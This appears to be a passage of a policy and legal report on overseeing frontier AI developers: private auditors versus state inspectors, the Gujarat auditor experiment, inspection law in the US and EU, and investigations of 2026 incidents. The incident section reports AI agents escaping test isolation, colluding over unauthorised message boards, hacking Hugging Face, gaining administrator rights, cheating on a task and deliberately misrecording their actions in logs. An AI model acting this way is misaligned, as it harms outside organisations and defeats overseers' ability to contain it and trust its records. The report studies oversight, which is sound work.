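Methods for testing models also go out of date quickly. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that the Act would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods, instead of fixing one method in law. Officials would set the goal and could remove a verifier that did poor work. A government inspectorate might need months of rulemaking to replace a test that models had learned to recognise.

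Private auditors could also limit the government's power over a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026 and that the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An inspector who answers to the president could use a safety visit to punish a critic. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would therefore each make their own procedure the only way federal officials could stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

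Private verification only partly reduces the danger of a government harassing a developer, because officials would still decide who may verify. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would grant and revoke licences. The Secretary could also stop a model without the Under Secretary's agreement.

### The case against them

The developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing would somewhat limit that competition. The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. But only a handful of companies are likely to meet the thresholds for a very large developer. A verifier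 that lost one of them as a client could lose much of its income, and competing verifiers would know why the client had left.

Officials might also never learn to judge models for themselves. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its proposed method was adequate. That requires staff who understand the methods, but those staff would have no models of their own to practise on. The June draft would have given oversight to the Center and authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act authorises no budget for the new office, and the fees it would collect from developers would cover only the cost of registering them.

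The problem would be worse if all the verifiers relied on the same weak test. Their reports would agree, and officials would have no results of their own to check them against. Aviation regulators face a similar problem when they let a manufacturer's staff certify its aircraft.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a large experiment that tested what happens when audited firms stop choosing and paying their auditors. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The regulator certified the auditors and could strike off dishonest ones, but each factory picked its own auditor and agreed the fee.

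The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories to follow new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

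Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people does not alone explain the improvement.

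The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites. Those sites had the most to fear from the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so honest reports probably worked because it was prepared to act on them.

The American plans differ in how much of this design they include:

| Plan | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Back-checks |
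|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | None known |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | None announced |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Developer | Developer; fee cannot depend on the result | None required |
| FRONTIER Act: verification | Developer, among licensed verifiers | Developer | Only if the Under Secretary orders one |
| Anthropic's October draft | Developer, among registered evaluators | Developer; fee cannot depend on the result | None known |
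| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| American AI Security Act | Congress names the NSA | Government | None known |

None of the plans for private auditors assigns them at random, pays them from a central fund or rewards them for accuracy. The ban on fees that depend on the result sounds similar to Gujarat's fixed fee, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks, but its repeat assessments would be occasional, so a verifier might never face one. Gujarat already had most of what the Act's licences would add when its auditors were reporting a violation rate of 7% instead of 59%.

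The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether back-checks alone would have been enough. Audits were also easier to check in that setting than they would be for AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again a few weeks later and compare the two numbers, but nobody can repeat a measurement to check whether a safety plan is "adequate". With only a few very large AI developers and perhaps as few verifiers, random assignment would also soon pair the same developers and verifiers again.

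Much of an AI audit, however, consists of facts that someone else could check. A second examiner could count how many test machines had internet access, compare a sample of logs with the originals or rerun the verifier's attacks on a sandbox. The Under Secretary could choose a few such findings at random from every report and send the Center's staff to recheck them. Congress would first have to give officials the power to enter the developer's building or access its systems, which the FRONTIER Act does not now do.

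## What did investigators obtain after the AI incidents of summer 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Apparently prompted by the news, Anthropic searched its records and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during similar tests.

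Officials learned of both incidents from the companies. The Indian Express reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the European Commission before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Act already required developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not compel answers or fine anyone until 2 August. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 did not require a report on the OpenAI incident, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

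| Investigator | Authority | Main evidence | Published by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own systems | Its own records and staff | 37-page report |
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | Traces left on its servers; help from OpenAI | 23-page report |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agreement with OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts; messages between agents; nine OpenAI researchers | 91-page report, after OpenAI's redactions |
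| Anthropic | Its own systems | More than 140,000 test runs | Account of three breaches |
| AI Office | AI Act | Documents and written replies from both companies | No findings |

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate seven questions. They spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

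The agreement excluded much of what a state inspector would want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would help. OpenAI also chose the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

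Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An official could use the same check on any company that selects the evidence it provides.

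The researchers could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages but could not rule it out. An early order to preserve the records might have reduced that doubt, but the AI Act provides for such orders only in cases about AI systems.

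The researchers also had far more transcripts than they could read. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

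Agents deliberately misrecorded actions in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. An inspector who relies on an agent's log therefore needs a second record to compare it with, preferably one the agent could not access.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

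The investigators also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. They acknowledged that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. A state inspector with a right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because access would not depend on an invitation.

### What the companies volunteered

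OpenAI promised a public technical report on 24 July, before the Commission gained its powers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, the same day as the outside review. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that its agents had also reached other companies' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also described an agent that was rewarded for completing a task after cheating on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Rewards during training shape what a model does later, so this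 is valuable evidence about the cause.

These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out. METR and Redwood Research did not check the claims in OpenAI's report and did not see it before publication. In May, OpenAI's models had left another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report that the AI Act required on this incident.

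Hugging Face's report offers a partial check because the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own machines, and OpenAI contributed to the report (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's count of three breaches comes from the company's own search. If each breach occurred in a single test run, about 1 in 47,000 runs contained one, and an inspector who examined 3,000 runs at random would have had a 94% chance of missing all three. To check the count, an outsider would need the full set of records and would have to repeat the search, or at least test Anthropic's search method on cases planted in the data.

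Neither OpenAI's report nor the outside review establishes why the models behaved as they did. METR thinks a full investigation would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training when it published its report.

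Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make developers publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Publication would let many more people look for omissions, but it could also expose security flaws and trade secrets. A legal duty to give the full records to an inspector would be easier to justify than a duty to publish them.

### What the AI Office asked for

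Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is the credible one, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission spoke about them publicly on 1 September, when AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step before a possible investigation.

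Requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Separate requests about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Press reports sometimes merge the two sets, wrongly suggesting that more than 30 companies had to explain how they contain their agents.

The security questions covered how developers prevented people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protected the buildings and machines that held it. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office also asked what access outside evaluators had, what developers had done about the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen,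 said the questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

The Commission did not name the companies that received its security questions in August. Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because officials were already in close contact with them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. In October, both companies received requests about the incidents, according to Bloomberg.

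By then both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office has not publicly explained its judgement, but its next questions suggest what was missing. Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The companies had little reason to volunteer that last piece of information, because it could help the Commission show that EU law applies.

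The office also turned to its scientific panel, which held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who examined the incident at OpenAI, as one of the panel's 60 members. Wijk knows the evidence better than almost anyone outside the company. But before appointing him to evaluate an OpenAI model, the Commission would have to consider METR's recent agreement with the company and the free credits. He may also be unable to share what OpenAI redacted.

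Employees could fill some of the gaps through an anonymous channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with model providers. Members of the public have a weaker route because the general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds products on a model can complain about its provider, but a company that was attacked by the model without building on it appears to have no formal complaint channel of its own.

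### Does the exemption for testing cover the incidents?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers who think the Act does not apply can point out that both companies were running tests, and that about 95% of the agents in the OpenAI attack came from a research model that the company did not intend to sell.

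The Commission disagrees, though its officials have described its position in different ways. In September the Commission told Soares that the safety duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The official whom Punto Informatico quoted in October said the Act applies only once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, gave a broader reading in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

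Article 2(8) depends on what a company is doing and when, not on any effect on the market. The closest wording to a market test is in the definition of systemic risk, which concerns dangers "having a significant impact on the Union market". But that definition determines which risks a provider must assess, and does not bring an exempt model back under the Act.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data. The break-in at Hugging Face reached real-world servers, but because it was accidental, it does not fit that definition well. A court might still decide that the agents were no longer part of a test once they attacked another company's computers, but it would be relying more on the law's purpose than on its wording.

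Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only in-house. The best textual support is recital 97, which says the duties should not apply to a provider's own model in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, if people's rights are unaffected. This implies that the duties can apply when an internal model is essential to a product, for instance because it generates the product's training data. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles leave out.

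The facts needed to test this argument are not public. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to find out whether OpenAI's research model would contribute to commercial models, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it used the model. The Commission can ask for this information even while the dispute is unresolved, because OpenAI also provides models on the EU market and must show that they comply.

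The Commission may have an easier case if it starts with the models on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, is publicly available. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU by early July, the exemption for work before release would no longer apply. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, so the version that attacked Hugging Face was never on the market. The Commission would presumably answer that switching off safeguards does not make Sol a different model. For Anthropic, the same question depends on which Claude models were involved and when each went on sale.

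The Article 55 duty to assess risks also covers those from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this approach, the Commission would accuse the companies of managing known dangers badly, without having to treat the escape itself as the breach. It would still have to connect the failure to a model the Act covers.

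The companies could also object that the incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August. The duties had applied for a year by then, so the Commission could answer that it was enforcing an existing obligation, especially if the failure continued into August. No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On the wording alone, the companies have the stronger argument about the research model, while the Commission's position on Sol looks stronger.

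### A test facility without a guaranteed model

Written replies cannot show whether OpenAI's repaired test environment would fail again. The Commission is building its own secure environments to examine the most advanced models, etailment reported, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It did not say which models it would test there.

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a second project, a secure platform for testing how models can help defend banks, hospitals and other critical services. It is due by the end of 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre will run simulated environments on the platform, according to the European Commission. The platform seems intended mainly to help organisations use AI safely, and may be separate from the AI Office's environments.

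Even with a secure facility, officials would need a model to test. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. For the OpenAI incident, officials would need the research model that the company has encrypted, and OpenAI could invoke the testing exemption to refuse to hand it over. They would also need a copy of the original test environment to look for its weaknesses.

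The office has few people for this work. In July a Commission official counted 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). AFP put the total at about 125 in October. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the requests, and officials were assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced any evaluation of the models involved or any finding that either company broke the law.

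## What rights does a firm have against an inspector?

If officials ask OpenAI or Anthropic for more than the companies volunteered in 2026, either company can challenge the demand in court. A government ministry has fewer defences against a public auditor. It may claim that some of its files are secret, but not that they are private property, because the constitution makes it answerable to other parts of the state.

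A private company has to answer officials only when a law requires it, and that law must respect the company's rights. Courts treat a company as a legal person, which can own property, sue, and claim some of the rights that people have against the state. It has fewer of these rights than a human being, which allows officials to obtain much of their evidence.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

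The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court applied it to workplace safety inspections. An inspector had asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho that nobody had complained about, and the owner had refused. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant.

Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. Police normally have to show a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. An inspector can instead show that the visit meets what the Supreme Court calls "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", such as a neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to visit. Safety inspectors still enter with the employer's consent or get a warrant, according to NOAA's *Workplace Inspections*, a US government training course.

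Officials can sometimes enter a "closely regulated" business without either. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a search in which police walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, checked identification numbers and found stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that the owner of such a business expects inspections and so has less privacy to lose. It set three conditions:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
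2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspections to expect and limiting officials' discretion over their time, place and scope.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, objected that if New York's few rules for junkyards amounted to close regulation, few businesses would escape the label. The Court later moved towards his view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The majority counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of case law: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

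For other businesses, *Patel* requires that the owner be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. Exceptions include consent and emergencies. The review can be simple: an officer can issue a subpoena without suspecting a breach, and an administrative law judge can hear any objection. The Supreme Court wanted to stop officers from using inspections as a pretext for harassment, a risk that Anthropic may take seriously after its dispute with the Pentagon.

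A state may not be able to avoid Fourth Amendment limits by making inspection a condition of a licence. Kansas required the owners of a licensed animal business to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. In June 2024 a federal appeals court told a lower court to examine whether the business was closely regulated and whether the searches were reasonable (Tenth Circuit, 2024). According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the appeals court also revived the owners' claim that Kansas could not make them give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence.

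State constitutions can protect companies more than the federal constitution does. In 1992, New York's highest court declined to follow *Burger* under the state's constitution, so New York's new AI office may need a judge's approval for a search that the federal constitution would allow without one.

### Documents, testimony and fines

Courts give agencies much more leeway to demand documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency need not suspect a breach, and "official curiosity" can be enough.

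A judge reviewing a demand for sandbox logs would ask whether the agency has authority over sandboxes and whether the logs are relevant to its inquiry. The developer could not defeat the demand by showing that it had probably obeyed the law. But it could ask the judge to narrow an overly broad demand, such as one for every message its staff had ever sent about agents.

A company also has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it must hand over documents that prove its own guilt. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), though it also held that the subpoena in that case demanded too much. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an executive who keeps company records must hand them over even if they would incriminate the executive personally. Prosecutors may use the records, but they may not tell a jury that the executive produced them.

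Employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination when officials question them. An engineer who left a sandbox connected to the internet can refuse to explain why if the answer could help convict them of a crime. The government can compel the answer by granting immunity, but then it cannot use the testimony against the engineer. Accepting that limit is worthwhile in many investigations into a company.

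The right to a jury affects how an agency may punish violations it finds. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud, because the claim resembled an ordinary fraud case, for which the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury. The Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that had let safety officials fine employers without a jury for breaching duties that did not exist in older law.

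If an agency fined a developer for deceiving customers about its sandbox, the case would be close to *Jarkesy*. A fine for refusing to let an inspector in looks more like the 1977 case. Congress could avoid the dispute by making the agency sue in federal court, but cases would then take longer.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given a federal agency data about its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the agency had promised to keep it confidential, but not if Monsanto had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure, because the company could not then reasonably expect secrecy.

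A developer would have a weak claim against inspectors who read its training code and kept it secret. The claim would be stronger if the inspectors had promised confidentiality and then published the code. Even if the claim succeeded, the developer would usually get compensation rather than a right to refuse the inspection.

Companies also have to show which information is secret. xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had argued in general terms that datasets can be valuable secrets, without alleging that its own were unusual. The Institute for Law & AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

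Firms are still likely to make broad claims of secrecy. An Oregon law makes drug companies report on price increases and lets the state publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The state had published none of them when the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that publication would always be a taking, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so its rulings affect most of the leading American developers.

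The drug companies also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. They objected most to having to explain why they had raised a price. The Ninth Circuit upheld the reporting duty under "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a state to show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, only if it requires a political or ideological statement. The ruling should help an official who asks a developer to explain why it released a model.

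Laws that make a company speak to the public are easier to challenge. The judge in xAI's case also applied intermediate scrutiny, because the training summaries help customers choose between products. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

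On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a distinction that may matter more for AI safety. California had ordered large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let the state require figures on a company's own emissions but found the risk reports likely unconstitutional. It reasoned that they called for subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue.

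Requiring a developer to say how many test machines had internet access on a given day resembles requiring the emissions figures. Requiring it to publish an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like requiring the climate-risk report. Several state AI laws and the FRONTIER Act rely on published risk assessments. A state could defend such a requirement by arguing that the developer is describing tests of its own product, and could ask for the most speculative parts in a confidential report.

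The appeal in xAI's case may clarify this. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later they had not published a decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

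### Could officials enter a training facility unannounced?

Suppose Congress passes this law: "Officials may enter any facility where a company trains a frontier model, at any time and without notice, and may examine any equipment or records there. A company that refuses entry shall pay $1 million a day."

The government would first have to show that frontier AI is closely regulated. It could quote a passage in *Burger* saying that new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, should not escape warrantless inspection merely because their regulation is recent. It could also cite the escapes of 2026 as proof of a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which the Supreme Court did not find in hotels. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government's reviews of new models have become "de facto licensing" since June, when the government used export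 controls to force Anthropic's models off the market.

The developer would reply that it needs no licence to train a model, and that existing laws mostly require documents. A court would probably agree today. It might decide differently if Congress combined licences, record-keeping duties and regular inspections in one detailed law, as New York did for junkyards.

If the court did find frontier AI closely regulated, it would apply *Burger*'s three conditions. The government would easily satisfy the first, because preventing attacks on other companies' computers is a substantial interest.

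On the second condition, necessity, the government could argue that an engineer can close a forbidden internet connection before an official can get a warrant. In *Burger*, the Court accepted a similar argument about stolen car parts, which pass quickly through a junkyard. But in *Patel*, it rejected the argument that hotels would falsify their registers if they could demand a review before the inspection. Officers can get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the owner, and arrive unannounced. A court could decide this condition either way, though a developer could point out that a training run lasting months is harder to hide than stolen car parts.

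The law would most clearly fail the third condition. The phrases "at any time" and "any equipment or records" don't limit the schedule or scope of inspections. Officials could visit one developer every day and never visit its rival. Some facilities also belong to cloud companies, so inspectors might see data from customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, raises a related concern about overseeing AI through the suppliers of computing power when this requires access to users' encrypted data.

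A safer version would have these provisions:

1. Officials inspect each facility twice a year and after any serious incident. A published plan lists the systems and records they will check.
2. Unless the company consents, officials must get a warrant from a federal judge. They may apply without telling the company, and must show either that the visit is due under the plan or that they have specific evidence of a breach.
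3. The warrant names the site, the hours, and the systems and records to be examined. It excludes other customers' data.
4. Officials may order the company to provide documents or remote access without a warrant. The company has five working days to object before a judge, and must preserve the relevant records and settings until the judge rules.
5. Penalties start only if the company defies a warrant, misses the deadline for objecting or disobeys the judge's ruling.
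6. Officials may enter without a warrant if waiting would risk serious and immediate harm. They must justify the entry to a judge the next day.

This version no longer depends on whether AI is closely regulated, and it keeps the advantage of surprise. It would also create little work for the courts. If ten developers had five facilities each, two visits a year to each facility would require at most 100 routine warrants. A developer may have to fix a security hole at once, so the law could allow an exception to the duty to preserve settings if the developer first saves a copy of the old configuration.

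The FRONTIER Act might face a similar challenge even though it would send private verifiers instead of officials. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that drug tests by private railways could count as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A developer facing fines of $1 million a day for refusing a verifier could ask for a neutral review before the fines began. The government would answer that the developer had chosen the verifier and signed a contract with it, but the law would have required the developer to hire one.

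### Is testing a model a search?

No American court appears to have decided whether officials who test a company's private model are conducting a search. If the company sells access to the model, an official can buy an account and ask the model questions like any other customer. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not searched the shop, and the same reasoning should cover ordinary queries to a public chatbot.

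A developer has a good argument that tests on an unreleased model, or on its weights, are a search. In *Patel*, the lower court treated the inspection of hotel registers as a search because the registers were private property and the hotels could keep others from reading them. Developers guard their weights far more closely than hotels guard a register, and testing can reveal abilities the company has told nobody about.

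Tests may also involve a seizure, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. The developer still possesses the model whether inspectors test it on the developer's machines or take a copy. But if they take a copy, the developer no longer controls who can use the model, and courts have not settled whether copying digital files is a seizure.

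The government would prefer to treat model access as a document demand, because a judge would then review it under the lenient *Morton Salt* test. It could point out that weights are files, and that American courts already let parties in civil cases inspect and test each other's electronic records. The developer could object that a document exists before officials ask for it, whereas a test produces new evidence. Demanding a car's service history, for example, is different from driving the car around a track.

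Testing becomes compelled work if officials need the developer's engineers to remove safeguards, retrain the model or build a connection for them. Apple objected to such work in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple argued that the order imposed an unreasonable burden and violated its freedom of speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on either argument.

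The government could cite a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that a suspect dialled. The help was minor, and the FBI paid for it. Giving officials an account with the safeguards already switched off might be just as easy for a developer, but having senior engineers spend weeks retraining a model would be harder.

Speech rights probably protect some parts of a model more than others. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a developer could not refuse an inspector access to the weights on the ground that giving access is forced speech, but it might still object on that ground to an order to write new code.

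Whether testing counts as a search or a document demand matters less if officials act under an order that a judge can review before any penalty. In *Patel*, the Court accepted this procedure for administrative searches, and it gives a company at least as much protection as *Morton Salt* requires for documents. An agency should therefore describe the tests in its order, use the developer's existing tools where it can and pay for substantial help. It would then have a strong case whichever way the judge classified the testing. An order for extensive new engineering work would still be doubtful without a law that clearly authorised it.

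### How European courts review an inspection

European judges developed their rules on firms' rights against inspectors mostly in competition cases. When the chemical company Hoechst refused to admit the European Commission's inspectors, the European Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission could enter business premises but needed the help of national authorities to overcome resistance. It also held that the right to respect for the home did not cover a company's offices.

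In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that a company's offices can count as its home under the European Convention on Human Rights. French officials had raided road-building companies and seized documents without a judge's authorisation. The court found that French law had given the companies too little protection against abuse.

Six months later, the Court of Justice took account of this ruling in *Roquette Frères*. The Court set out the limited review that Article 75a of the AI Act now adopts. Under it, a national judge can block an arbitrary or excessive use of force but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

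A judge does not always have to approve an inspection in advance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that a company can have enough protection if judges fully review the inspection afterwards. Before the first inspection of the railway company, the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint that the inspection did not cover, and they found documents relating to it. The Court still annulled two later inspection decisions that resulted from this.

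The ruling is also relevant to the Dublin memo about a model's test results that officials find while checking a chatbot. If the AI Office had told the officials about the suspected test results before the visit, the developer could argue that they had come to look for the memo.

A company has more protection against self-incrimination in Europe than in the United States. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and factual answers but cannot make a company admit a breach. Under this rule, the AI Office could ask OpenAI when it first saw agents using an unauthorised message board and demand the logs. It could not order the company to answer "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?" and would have to prove that failure from the facts.

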